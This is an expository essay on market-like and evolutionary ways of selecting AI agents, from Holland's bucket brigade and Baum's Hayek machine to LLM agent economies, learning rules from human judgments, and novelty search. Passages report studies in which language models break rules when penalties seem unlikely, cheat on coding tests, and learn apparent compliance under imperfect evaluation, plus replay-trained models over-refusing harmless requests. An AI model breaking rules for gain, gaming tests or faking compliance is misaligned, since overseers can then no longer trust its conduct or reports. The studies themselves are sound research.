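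Copying weakens the 1968 argument less, because nobody knows how well a new variant works until somebody runs it. But this alone doesn't favor a market, since AlphaEvolve also finds new programs using a criterion written by one customer. The need for discovery supports distributed selection specifically when people don't yet know which results are worth having, as with the Walkman.

### Holland's bucket brigade

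In an economy of programs, rewards often come at the end of a long chain of actions, and the early steps that made them possible earn nothing directly. The computer scientist John Holland's solution to this credit problem was the bucket brigade, in which each program pays the one before it.

Holland's programs were classifiers, simple rules that respond to certain messages by posting others. Each rule has a "strength" that works as its money. According to the patent *Method of controlling a classifier system*, rules that help produce useful results gain strength, and the system periodically replaces weak rules with new ones. The system can't process every message, so rules use their strength to bid to get theirs accepted.

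In Holland's (1985) version, a rule's income comes from the rules active at the next step, which are in effect its customers. When the environment gives a reward, the rules active at that moment also share it equally. Holland calls the environment the system's "ultimate consumer". A rule is likely to profit only if its usual customers do, and their profits depend on their own customers, and so on up to the rules that share the reward.

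The equal shares turned out to be a weakness. Suppose three useful rules are active when a reward of 12 arrives, so each gets 4. If a useless fourth rule is also active, each gets only 3. Selection then favors rules that are active when rewards arrive, whether or not they helped earn them.

### Baum's Hayek machine

Eric Baum tried to fix this by making ownership clear, and named the resulting system after Hayek. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, he expected three benefits from prices. The price of an agent's turn would come to estimate the future reward from using it, the agent with the highest estimate would act next, and a newcomer could enter only if it was expected to do better than its direct competitors.

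*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a later version. Its agents are small programs that have money and trade ownership of the entire world they act on. At each auction, every agent simulates its own action, estimates the value of the result, and bids that amount or all its wealth, whichever is less. The highest bidder pays the previous owner and becomes the only agent allowed to act. It keeps any reward that arrives, then sells the world at the next auction. An owner can keep the world by outbidding the others, which costs it nothing because it pays itself.

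Profit determines fitness. An agent that has more than ten times the standard starting capital creates a mutated child, funds the child from its own wealth, and typically receives a tenth of the child's profits plus a small fixed sum. The system removes an agent whose wealth falls below its starting capital and returns what is left to its creator. Agents also pay a small tax on the computation they use.

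Baum and Durdanovic thought the design worked because everything had an owner, all trades were voluntary, and money was conserved, so whatever one agent paid, another received. Payments between agents then cancel out, and the agents as a group can gain only what the world pays them. A newcomer might get rich for a while by selling to agents that overpay, but those agents go broke, so in the long run an agent can earn money only by helping the group get more reward.

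Other experiments broke these rules on purpose. When auction winners were picked at random, with better odds for higher bids, the system never solved problems larger than six blocks. When new agents arrived with money from outside, or a bug created money, agents learned to exploit that money and stopped cooperating on the task. When taxes drained money too quickly, the economy collapsed, leaving essentially random agents.

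Blocks World is a puzzle in which a program must copy a stack of colored blocks by moving others around in a small space, with a reward only at the end. Starting from random code, the best run solved almost 90 percent of problems with 200-block stacks, using sequences of hundreds of agents. "Cleaners" removed wrong blocks, "stackers" added right ones, and "closers" declared the job done. Genetic programming, which evolves whole programs by their scores, reliably solved only stacks of four or five blocks in the same programming language.

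The 200-block result depended on a hand-written function that counted how many blocks were already correct. Without it, the system reached about 50 blocks. The system also learned to solve about half of a scrambled Rubik's Cube before it stalled, because the next useful piece of code was too long to find by mutation. Exchange could give credit to good agents only after mutation had produced them.

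### Economy of Minds

In *Economy of Minds* (June 2026), Qi, Su and colleagues rebuilt the Hayek machine with language models as the agents. The agents all use the same frozen model and differ only in their prompts, bids and wealth.

1. Each agent has one prompt for deciding whether to wake up and another for acting. Agents that decide to wake up in the current situation are eligible.
2. The eligible agent with the highest bid wins the right to act.
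3. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, or to "the house" if it is first. It then acts and collects any reward.
4. Every agent periodically pays rent, so an agent that never does anything useful runs out of money.
5. The system deletes bankrupt agents. It replaces some of them with amended versions whose prompts try to correct what went wrong.
6. The wealthiest agents become parents, and the system adds slightly altered copies of them to the population.

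Suppose agent A wins the first auction with a bid of 3, agent B wins the second with a bid of 5, and B's action earns a final reward of 10. A pays 3 to the house and receives 5 from B, for a gain of 2. B pays 5 and receives 10, for a gain of 5. Together they gain 7, which is the reward minus A's bid. A profits even though it receives no reward from the task, because it left the work in a state that B was willing to pay for.

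Penalties for bad work also pass back to earlier agents, but with a delay. If A's work gets worse and the final reward drops to 4, B loses 1 every time while A still gains 2. A's earnings fall only after B goes bankrupt and no other agent will pay 5 for A's work.

Each agent in this system sets its bid the first time it is eligible and never changes it. It bids slightly more than the highest competing bid, which guarantees it one trial. Prices adjust because agents with bad bids disappear. If B earns 10 by paying 5, a copy of B can enter at 5.1 and take its place, then another at 5.2, until entering is no longer profitable. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the language model set bids, giving every agent the same bid, and making bids proportional to wealth, but the fixed rule worked best.

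In a recurring situation, the highest surviving bid provably ends up within one entry premium of what the best possible agent would earn there. If that agent would earn 10 and the maximum premium is 0.5, the bid settles between 9.5 and 10. The proof assumes that payoffs are stable and that a nearly optimal agent has some chance of entering whenever bids are too low. The second assumption takes for granted much of what Hayek wanted competition to explain, so the theorem shows that the market will keep and price a good agent but not that anyone will discover one.

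Bankruptcy is also a limited safeguard. It eventually removes a single agent that keeps bidding more than its work is worth, but colluding agents can pass money among themselves without the group losing any. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that such a cartel can survive, or even become a monopoly, as long as it doesn't lose money to outsiders overall.

Newcomers receive their starting money from the system instead of a parent, which is one of the changes that made the Hayek machine collapse. Qi and colleagues don't report a similar collapse. Fixed bids may be part of the reason, since extra money can keep a bad agent alive longer but can't raise its bid.

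### Results on five kinds of task

Qi and colleagues mostly used weak agents in their economy. They call an agent "partial" if it has a narrow role, few tools or little room to write, and "complete" if it can attempt the whole task alone. On MATH, a set of competition problems, planners, executors and verifiers built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B could write only 64 to 256 tokens (short pieces of text) per turn. On Finance-Agent-Bench, which asks questions about company filings, each agent had one of four tools. A third task, FrontierScience-Research, poses open-ended scientific problems. The other two tasks were arranging computations on an AI chip to save energy and time, and reducing the cost of moving data between clouds in the Cloudcast benchmark.

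The comparison systems included ReAct, a complete agent that works through a task step by step, and GEA, whose complete agents improve by sharing experience. In Multi-Agent Debate, partial agents discuss the problem without a market. DOSA is a specialized chip-optimization method that doesn't use language models, and OpenEvolve is the open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve.

| Task | Economy, average | Economy, best run | Comparisons |
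|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, accuracy | 43.9% | 57.0% | Complete agent 51.9% |
| Finance, accuracy | 52.5% | 65.0% | ReAct 45.0%, GEA 50.0%, Debate 50.0% |
| Science, accuracy | 8.5% | 20.0% | GEA 1.8% average, 5.0% best |
| Chip design, energy × delay (lower is better) | 39.3 across 24 cases | not listed | ReAct 43.1, DOSA 80.2 |
| Cloudcast, cost (lower is better) | 673 | 657 | OpenEvolve 930, repeated sampling 999 |

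Qi and colleagues' main comparison on MATH uses the economy's best run, according to their ablation table (a comparison of altered versions of the system). That run scored 57.0 percent, against 51.9 percent for the complete agent, a single agent without restrictions. The economy's mean score was 43.9 percent, far above its untrained score of 15.9 percent but eight points below the complete agent. With a second small model, Gemma-2-9B, the economy's accuracy rose from 4.2 to 45.1 percent, against 44.3 percent for the complete agent.

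The finance and science results look better for the economy, since its averages also beat the comparisons. Both test sets had only 20 tasks, however, so a ten-point lead amounts to about two tasks. On Cloudcast, the economy's average cost was 28 percent below OpenEvolve's. The economy ran for 30 episodes and OpenEvolve for 300 iterations, but one episode could include more than 20 actions, so the two counts aren't directly comparable.

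In the finance ablations, removing auctions lowered the mean from 52.5 to 48.0 percent, removing mutated copies of wealthy agents lowered it to 33.5, and removing amended replacements for failed agents lowered it to 26.0. Most of the benefit therefore came from copying and replacing agents, which a designer-run population can also do. On MATH, multiplying the rent by ten, cutting rewards to a fifth or quadrupling them lowered the mean by only two to five points.

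Specialists also remained competitive in the market. When Qi and colleagues added a finance agent with all four tools, its lineage grew briefly, then shrank back to one agent, while some groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents. The four-tool agent's prompt had accumulated general cautions, while the specialists' prompts had become more precise about their own tools.

Most of these experiments don't test Hayek's larger claim. The researchers already had a way to score every answer, so the experiments show how well exchange distributes credit for a known goal. The chip task comes closest to discovery. The economy received rewards only for new records, yet its best designs repeatedly kept partial results in fast on-chip memory, a technique that engineers already knew but nobody had put in the prompts or the reward.

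### Who chooses the ends

The main objection to calling any of this an alternative to a designer is that people still decided what success meant. Baum and Durdanovic chose the puzzles and the reward for solving them. Qi and colleagues chose the rewards, the rent, the auction rules and the starting roles. In Cloudcast, they allowed only one kind of agent to bid near the end of an episode. They also chose the order of the training problems, and on MATH, starting with the hardest ones lowered final accuracy from about 57 to 47 percent.

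These systems are economies in Hayek's strict sense, not market orders, because everything in them serves one set of goals. The auction assigns agents credit for a reward but can't determine whether the reward was worth pursuing. As the Cosmos Institute puts it, "A reward function can't evaluate its own weights." If the designers misspecify the score, accurate credit will enrich the agents that best serve the wrong goal.

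A defender of exchange can reply that markets don't choose ends in Hayek's account either, since people bring their own. An artificial economy could work the same way if its money came from thousands of users, each paying for what they wanted, instead of from one score. Its designer would still write the rules of ownership and payment, but that takes much less knowledge than ranking the agents, just as a legislature can outlaw theft without knowing what anyone plans to buy. Even with a single reward, the designer needs to know less than a planner would. In the chip experiment, Qi and colleagues had to specify what a good result was, but not which agents or techniques would produce it.

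This reply works for distributed selection among real users, but none of the experiments above tested that kind of selection, since all of them paid agents from a reward that researchers defined. The reply also makes the rules sound more neutral than they are. An agent that earns 20 once every 50 episodes averages 0.4 per episode, so it can survive a rent of 0.3 per episode but not one of 0.5. Whoever sets the rent therefore decides whether rarely needed skills stay in the population.

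Payment also measures intended value imperfectly. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) argues against Hayek that, because innovation has unpredictable consequences, fast discovery doesn't prove that competition serves the common good. Users with more money have more influence over which agents spread, and people who aren't part of a sale have none. For example, an agent that collects debts by harassing borrowers could earn well from lenders and so leave many copies.

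## The case for learning trade-offs from human judgments

Lenders may pay well for an agent that harasses borrowers, but few people who read its messages would call them acceptable. Some researchers would base the selection criterion on such judgments, so nobody has to decide in advance how much a finished task is worth compared with a broken rule.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, turned this idea into a mathematical model in November. Their agent has two aims that sometimes conflict. For example, an assistant asked to share a document can send it, which completes the task (the "task action"), or withhold it, which observes a rule of conduct (the "conduct action"). Copies of the agent multiply if they take the action people reward, and disappear otherwise. Brennan and colleagues call this shaping of behavior by human rewards "socialization".

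### Why a lineage does best by dividing its copies

Suppose all the copies in a lineage face the same situation, and each takes either a task action or a conduct action. In each generation, people reward only one of these actions, and it is the same one for every copy. A copy that took the rewarded action leaves m copies, and a copy that took the other leaves none. People reward the task action in 80 percent of generations and the conduct action in the other 20 percent, but nobody knows in advance which action they will reward in a given generation.

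A single copy has the best odds if it always chooses the task, since it then succeeds 80 percent of the time. But if every copy does that, the whole lineage dies out the first time people reward conduct. Suppose m = 2 and people reward the task in four out of five generations.

| Share of copies choosing the task | Growth factor when people reward the task | Growth factor when people reward conduct | Size after five generations, starting from 1 |
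|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.62 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

The lineage that sends 80 percent of its copies to the task grows fastest. Each of its copies succeeds only 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80 percent for a copy that always chooses the task.

The general result needs one formula. Let p be how often people reward the task action and f the share of copies that take it. The lineage grows by mf in a task generation and by m(1 − f) in a conduct generation. Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so the long-run rate is the average of the logarithms:

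**growth rate = log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)**

If a lineage takes an action with frequency f and people reward that action with frequency p, raising f slightly adds growth at the rate p/f and removes it at the rate (1 − p)/(1 − f). These rates are equal only when f equals p, so the fastest-growing lineage takes each action as often as people reward it.

This is known as probability matching. Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, derived it for organisms that choose between two actions, one of which yields three offspring 60 percent of the time and the other three the rest of the time. They offered it as an explanation for a habit that had long puzzled economists. People who guess the tosses of a biased coin tend to split their guesses in proportion to the odds, although they would be right more often if they always guessed the likelier side.

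Growth measures fitness, however, and the assistant's users may want something else. The fastest-growing lineage avoids extinction by matching, but its copies take the wrong action 32 percent of the time. If every copy always chose the task, users would see the wrong action only 20 percent of the time, until the lineage disappeared.

### Growth regret

Brennan and colleagues compare policies by growth regret, the long-run growth a lineage loses by behaving differently from the fastest-growing behavior. Subtracting a lineage's growth rate from the best possible one gives

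**growth regret = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))**

This regret is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, between how often people reward each action and how often the lineage takes it. It is zero only when the two agree. If p is 0.8 and a lineage sends 90 percent of its copies to the task, its regret is 0.044 per generation, and after 100 generations it is about 1 percent as large as the matching lineage. Regret falls quickly as the error shrinks, to only 0.009 at 85 percent. In an environment with many situations, the total regret is an average that gives more weight to common ones.

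The formula also covers rules without exceptions. The best share is zero when people never reward the task action (p = 0), and between zero and one when they sometimes do. A lineage could therefore use the same kind of feedback to learn which rules are absolute and which allow compromise.

### When copies face separate judgments

Matching is best only because every copy faces the same verdict. Suppose instead that each copy serves its own customer and that, in every generation, 80 percent of customers want the task done. The lineage then grows by a factor of m(0.8f + 0.2(1 − f)) per generation. This factor increases with f, so every copy should choose the task. With m = 2, a lineage that does this (f = 1) grows by a factor of 1.6 per generation, while a matching lineage (f = 0.8) grows by a factor of only 1.36.

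In between, the best share depends on how much of the uncertainty is common to all copies. It is 88 percent if one verdict applies to all copies in half the generations, and 97 percent if that happens in one generation out of ten.

A platform that changes its policy for all copies at once applies the same judgment to every copy, while customers who decide one by one whether to keep an agent judge the copies separately. The case for matching is therefore strongest when a central party controls copying, or when opinion shifts everywhere at the same time. Under the distributed selection that Hayek's followers favor, the model predicts that a lineage will always do what most customers want. Customers in the minority slow its growth a little but don't change which behavior grows fastest.

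The result also depends on unsuccessful copies leaving no descendants. If copies that break a rule leave a tenth of the usual number, the best share in the 80 percent example rises from 80 to 89 percent. If rule-breakers leave none but copies that refuse a wanted task leave half the usual number, and people reward the task no more than half the time, a lineage does best by always refusing. A developer can change what selection favors by changing how harshly it treats each kind of mistake, even if people's judgments stay the same.

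### Task-only, fixed and learned policies

Designers seldom know how often people will reward each action, and Brennan and colleagues compare three ways to handle this. The simplest is a task-only policy, which always completes the task. Selection favors this policy in a sandbox, a test environment where an automated scorer checks only whether the task got done, because any copy that holds back for the sake of good conduct leaves no descendants. A lineage that does extremely well in the sandbox can therefore die out soonest among people.

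A fixed linear policy gives each aim a permanent weight. Let T be the task stakes, such as the urgency of a request, and C the conduct stakes, such as how sensitive the document is. With weights a and b,

**probability of the task action = 1 / (1 + e^(−(aT − bC)))**

Brennan and colleagues tested this policy in a simulated environment with 144 equally common situations. When the conduct stakes are below 2, people weigh the two aims against each other. In the 60 situations where the stakes are 2 or higher, they never reward the task action. The weights with the lowest growth regret are a = 2.18 and b = 2.98.

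With those weights, the assistant sometimes shares a document that it should never share. If the document's conduct stakes are 2.5, the assistant shares it 0.5 percent of the time when the task stakes are 1, 29 percent when they are 3, and 97 percent when they are 5. It is more likely to share than not once the task stakes pass 3.4. A heavier weight on conduct would raise that threshold, but a large enough T would still outweigh a fixed bC. The designer could make the assistant ignore task stakes by setting a to zero. The assistant would then send any document at most half the time, even when people nearly always want it sent, and its regret would rise from 0.074 to 0.32.

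A learned policy keeps a count for each situation. If the situation has come up n times and people rewarded the task k of those times, the share of copies taking the task action is

**f = (1 + k) / (2 + n)**

The extra 1 and 2 represent an even-handed starting belief. After ten cases in which people rewarded the task eight times, the share is 9/12, or 75 percent. After 139 cases in which people never rewarded it, the share is 1/141, or 0.7 percent. The formula doesn't include the task's stakes, so a more valuable task can't justify a violation in a familiar situation.

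Selection can produce the same behavior even if no agent learns. If many lineages have fixed shares spread evenly between zero and one, then as the better-fitting lineages multiply, the average share across the population follows exactly the same formula.

After 20,000 generations, or about 139 encounters with each situation, the learned policy's regret was 0.005, about a fifteenth of the best fixed policy's. The task-only lineage lasted 1.6 generations on average. But the learned policy took about 1,260 generations to overtake the fixed one. Even at the end, it broke the rule more often than the fixed policy in 20 of the 60 situations where people never reward the task. In a new situation, it has only its starting belief and takes the task action half the time. It can do better by using what it learned from similar cases, if it can identify which cases are similar.

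The comparison doesn't show that a single score is a bad criterion, because, as Brennan and colleagues point out, the learned policy can also be written with one score for each action. The learned policy's advantage is that experience can change those scores separately in each situation.

### Do language models weigh rules against rewards?

Some language models behave as if they can trade a rule for savings when they are told that the penalty is modest and unlikely. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) had twelve models choose a supplier under a regulation that required environmental certification. Certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the prompt added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100 to 34 percent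 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 percent for Gemma 4 31B, although five models still complied every time.

Pressure can also change behavior suddenly. In one scenario in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), a cost target eventually fell to 2,200 yuan, below the legal wage floor of 2,320. Within a single phase, seven of eight models went from full compliance to violating the rule 90 to 100 percent of the time. Other evidence fits fixed weights less well. In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), agents broke rules more often when a shortcut became more useful or indispensable, but raising the stakes of the task had less effect. A fixed linear policy that gives stakes any weight should respond to them even when the shortcut stays the same.

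### How long learned conduct lasts

An agent that has learned a rule from people may later go through more training in a sandbox. Suppose that in one situation it has seen people reward conduct 100 times and never reward the task. After n sandbox encounters with the same situation, each of which rewards the task, the share of copies breaking the rule is

**(1 + n) / (102 + n)**

The share reaches one half at n = 100, so it takes 100 contrary observations to offset the original 100. An evaluator will probably see a violation much sooner. If the evaluator checks one randomly chosen copy at each encounter, the chance of seeing a violation is 1/102 the first time, 2/103 the second and 12/113 the twelfth. Together, these chances make it more likely than not that the evaluator has seen at least one violation by the twelfth check, when about 89 percent of copies still follow the rule.

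The time to reversal grows in proportion to the amount of experience, but the time to the first violation grows only with its square root. After 1,000 conduct observations, reversal takes 1,000 contrary observations, but the median first violation comes after 37. The first violation comes even sooner in large deployments. If the evaluator checks 100 copies at once after 100 conduct observations, the chance of at least one violation at the first sandbox encounter is 63 percent.

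All this assumes that the agent counts every observation it has made. An agent that instead moves its behavior a tenth of the way toward each new observation reverses that behavior within seven sandbox encounters, no matter how long people trained it. Because it forgets, such an agent can follow human judgments as they change, but it keeps a rule only if people continue to reward the rule.

### Experiments with and without replay

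Brennan and colleagues then tested small neural networks in the same 144 situations. Each network took the task stakes and conduct stakes as inputs and gave the probability of the task action. Prediction networks learned to predict which action people would reward, while reinforcement networks learned to repeat actions that had earned them rewards. Some networks trained only on the newest observation, and others used replay, training on observations drawn from their whole history. All took the same number of training steps.

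The networks spent 20,000 generations with human rewards and then 3,000 in a sandbox, or about 21 encounters per situation. The table gives averages over five runs. "Unfamiliar stakes" is a situation where people would never reward the task but the task stakes are twice as high as any in training.

| Learner | Regret after human phase | Rule-breaking at unfamiliar stakes | Rule-breaking after sandbox |
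|---|---|---|---|
| Counting rule | 0.0048 | 50% | 13% |
| Prediction, full replay | 0.0011 | 9% | 12% |
| Prediction, no replay | 0.13 | 8% | over 99% |
| Reinforcement, full replay | 1.1 | 69% | at most 0.01% |
| Reinforcement, no replay | 1.3 | 83% | 100% |

In the sandbox, the prediction network with replay behaved much like the counting rule, and its resistance grew roughly in line with the theory across longer and shorter human phases. Without replay, the prediction networks lost the rule within a few encounters at every learning rate tried.

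The reinforcement network with replay has high regret because it always takes whichever action people reward more often, so a lineage built on it would soon die out under shared verdicts. Yet it followed the rule almost perfectly in the sandbox, because its stored history for those situations still contained far more rewards for conduct than for the task. Anyone who cared only about rule-breaking in familiar situations would choose this network over the one with the lowest regret. At unfamiliar stakes, though, it broke the rule 69 percent of the time.

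Replay also preserves bad lessons. When the sandbox came first, with about 14 encounters per situation, the prediction network with replay still broke the rule about 10 percent of the time after 20,000 generations with people. Without replay, the network's rate of rule-breaking fell below 10 percent in about 30 generations.

Later training causes a similar problem in language models. According to *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), it can weaken a model's safe behavior even when the new data are harmless. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two language models on three ordinary tasks in turn, mixing 500 safety examples into every 5,000 task examples. On Mistral-7B, this replay left the success rate of harmful requests an average of 51 points below its starting level, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests that merely looked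 dangerous by 53 points. Training the model to imitate its own earlier outputs on the same examples changed both rates by only about 5 points. Replay can thus keep a language model cautious, but with these examples it made the model more cautious than before instead of preserving the balance that people had taught it.

### When a prohibition beats learning

A learner never completely stops breaking a rule, because its formula always leaves some chance of the task action, while a prohibition removes that action altogether. Brennan and colleagues place learning and prohibition on one scale by varying the belief an agent starts with. A strong starting belief acts like thousands of imaginary observations in favor of following the rule, and a prohibition acts like infinitely many. A designer can also make the agent nearly certain at the start that the rule has no exceptions, a belief it abandons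 as soon as it sees one.

The table covers 139 encounters with one situation. The third column matters if a single violation ends the whole deployment, for instance because a regulator halts it. In the last column, the rule is a mistake because people reward the task action 5 percent of the time. In that case, the deployment ends if none of its 100 copies takes that action when people reward it.

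| Starting belief | Expected violations by one copy if the rule is right | Chance that 100 copies avoid any violation | Chance that 100 copies survive if the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 4.5 | under 0.01% | 92% |
| 10,000 imaginary observations | 0.014 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 99.9% sure of no exceptions | 0.001 | 91% | 0.5% |
| Prohibition | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

A prohibition is the best choice if the designer is certain of the rule, especially when one violation is fatal. It also withstands any amount of sandbox training, whereas the agent that is 99.9 percent sure loses its certainty at the first sandbox encounter and then resists no better than the even-handed learner. But if the rule is wrong, the prohibition is fatal, and the lineage lasts only 20 encounters on average. Brennan and colleagues therefore recommend prohibitions for particular situations where the designer is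 sure, and learning elsewhere. If the designer is unsure and one violation would end the deployment, none of these options is safe.

The last column probably overstates the penalty for a mistaken prohibition. An assistant that wrongly refuses to send a document will annoy its user, but few operators would delete every copy of it as a result. If copies that wrongly refuse keep half their usual descendants, there is a third option. The agent can estimate how often people reward the task and refuse whenever its estimate is at or below one half, so that evidence can lift the prohibition. After 100 conduct observations, such an agent would not break the rule in its first 100 sandbox encounters, whereas the ordinary learner is likely to break it by the twelfth.

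Clearer instructions may sometimes be enough, because some of what looks like a badly weighted trade-off may just be confusion about what people asked for. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested models on coding problems in which the tests contradicted the written specification. Five models had cheated in 88 percent of the relevant cases, but none cheated in 280 episodes once the instructions said which should take priority. Still, zero violations in 280 episodes is compatible with a true rate of about 1 percent, and at that rate, at least one of 100 deployed copies would probably break the rule the first time they all faced the situation.

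### Whose judgments count

The model depends on p, how often people reward the task action, but p doesn't show who those people are or why they disagree. Suppose 60 percent of users always want their assistant to send a certain kind of document and 40 percent never want it sent. Then p is 0.6, the same as if every user wanted it sent 60 percent of the time. An assistant that sends the document 60 percent of the time makes mistakes with both groups, although it could satisfy everyone if it could tell the groups apart.

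People who don't take part in the judging have no influence. Brennan and colleagues accept that their method reproduces whatever its environment rewards, whether or not people ought to reward it. With learning from judgments, the designer doesn't have to set the weights, but someone still has to choose the judges and decide how much each counts.

The judges must also see accurately what the agent did, because the model assumes that no agent can influence the verdict. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) gives reason to doubt this assumption. It trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, and found that gains in performance consistently came with more misaligned behavior. Lo and Zhao also cite evidence that optimizing harder against a learned model of human ratings can widen the gap between the rating and true quality. Another of their companion papers, *The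 Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), shows that strong penalties combined with imperfect evaluation can favor apparent compliance. More feedback doesn't fix this error, because the agent only gets better at earning approval.

Real agents also have more than the two options in the model. An assistant unsure about sending a document could ask whether the recipient has permission to see it. In many cases that would be better than having some copies of the assistant send it and others withhold it.

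### What language models would have to show

Developers already train language models on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to give responses that the reward model scores highly, without moving too far from its earlier behavior. This can produce flexible trade-offs that no one wrote down. But raising a predicted score is a different goal from matching how often people reward each action, and the small reinforcement networks show that the two goals can lead to very different behavior.

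Nobody has tested the model's main predictions on a language model. Brennan and colleagues propose training an open-weight language model on tasks that conflict with a rule, varying the task stakes and the conduct stakes separately. The language model would resemble the fixed linear policy if it broke the rule more often as the task became more valuable, or a learner that treats similar cases alike if it broke the rule equally often at all stakes. They would then move the language model to a sandbox, with and without replay, and count how many encounters pass before the first violation and before most of its choices reverse. They would also run the two phases in the opposite order to measure how much human feedback it takes to undo habits learned in a sandbox.

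## The case against a single fixed objective

Human judges, designers' scores and buyers' payments can reward only what looks good at the time. If a valuable system has to start out looking useless, selection by any of these is likely to discard it early. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued in *Abandoning Objectives* that this danger grows as the goal becomes more ambitious.

Lehman and Stanley criticized the objective function, a score that rises as a variant gets closer to a goal. Such a score works if the variants along the way also score well, but often they don't. Their example is the finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you try to pull your fingers out. Anyone who measured progress by the distance between the fingers would keep pulling, but the way out begins with pushing them together. Lehman and Stanley call such intermediate steps "stepping stones". They call a problem deceptive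 if a search that follows the score is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time. A problem can be deceptive in this sense without any AI system misleading anyone.

Researchers already had remedies, such as keeping the population varied or leading it through a series of easier tasks. Lehman and Stanley objected that the same score still ultimately guides selection in a varied population. A series of tasks requires the designer to know the intermediate steps in advance, which may be impossible for an ambitious goal.

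### The deceptive maze

*Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) tested the argument on a simulated robot that had 400 time steps to get through a maze. A small neural network steered it, using six sensors for the distance to nearby walls and four for the direction of the goal. The mazes had dead ends that led toward the goal, so a robot could stop close to the goal with a wall in between. In the harder maze, robots had to explore places with much lower scores before finding the way through.

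Lehman and Stanley evolved populations of 250 networks that each controlled a robot, and compared three ways of selecting them. The first scored each robot as 300 minus its final distance from the goal. The second selected at random. The third, novelty search, ignored the goal and rewarded robots for stopping where no robot had stopped before.

1. The program runs a robot and records its behavior, which here means only the place where it stops.
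2. It finds the 15 nearest stopping places among those of the current population and an archive of earlier robots.
3. The average distance to those places is the robot's novelty.
4. If the novelty is above a threshold, the stopping place enters the archive, so later robots earn little by returning to it.
5. The most novel robots produce the next networks.

With k neighbors μ₁ to μₖ, the novelty of a behavior x is

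**ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]**

In an example with k = 3, one robot stops in a crowded dead end 40 units from the goal, and its nearest neighbors are 2, 3 and 4 units away. Its score is 260 and its novelty is 3. Another stops in an empty corridor 150 units from the goal, with neighbors 20, 25 and 30 units away, so its score is 150 and its novelty is 25. Selection by score favors the robot in the dead end, and novelty search favors the one in the corridor. If the only route to the goal runs through that corridor, selection by score breeds from the wrong robot.

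| Selection | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Random | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed an average of 18,274 trials, while the goal-based score needed 56,334. On the hard maze, the goal-based score was no more useful than choosing parents at random. Novelty search also did better in later, harder tests. In the most deceptive maze in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), objective-based search failed in all 100 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 48. Surprise search, which rewards behavior that differs from predictions based on earlier generations, succeeded in 67.

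The walls in these mazes keep novelty search from wandering forever by limiting what a robot can do. Once the population has crashed into every nearby wall, a robot has to steer to end up somewhere new. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, robots could score as novel by driving off into empty space, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for search using the goal-based score.

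A maze built to be deceptive favors a method that ignores the score, so the walking result is useful additional evidence. Over 50 runs with a two-legged robot, novelty search produced walkers that covered an average of 4.04 meters in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 meters for selection on distance. Lehman and Stanley still warn against concluding that novelty search is better in general. It does not select for refinements to a solution it has already found, so they suggest using an ordinary objective to tune its best results.

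### Keeping the best variant of each kind

Quality-diversity search combines the two aims by keeping the best variant of each kind instead of the best overall. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, one of the simplest such methods. The user chooses a performance measure and a few dimensions on which variants can differ, such as a robot's height and weight. Dividing each dimension into ranges gives a grid, and each cell holds the best variant found for it, called its "elite".

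1. The program creates some random variants and puts each in the cell that matches its features. If two belong in the same cell, the better one stays.
2. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a changed copy of the elite there.
3. It measures the copy's performance and features.
4. If the matching cell is empty, or its elite performs worse, the copy takes the cell. Otherwise the program discards the copy.
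5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it runs out of time or fills enough cells.

The lender described earlier is in a fishing town, where boats earn nothing in winter. Suppose a developer measures loan models by accuracy on a national sample and sorts them by how many months of income they examine and how many inputs they use. The run starts with models A, B and C.

| Model | Months of income | Inputs | National accuracy | Outcome |
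|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | over 10 | 90% | Fills a cell |
| B | 12 | up to 10 | 81% | Fills a cell |
| C | 3 | up to 10 | 84% | Fills a cell |
| D, copied from A | 3 | over 10 | 88% | Discarded, since A is better |
| E, copied from B | 12 | up to 10 | 83% | Replaces B |
| F, copied from E | 12 | over 10 | 86% | Fills the last cell |
| G, copied from F | 12 | over 10 | 93% | Replaces F |

A search for the best overall model would have kept A and dropped B at the start. B is the only early model that uses a full year of income, so the fishing town would have lost the model that suited it. In this example the developer would also have lost G, the most accurate model of all, because G descends from B. The grid doesn't guarantee that a weaker early model will lead to a better one, but it keeps that possible.

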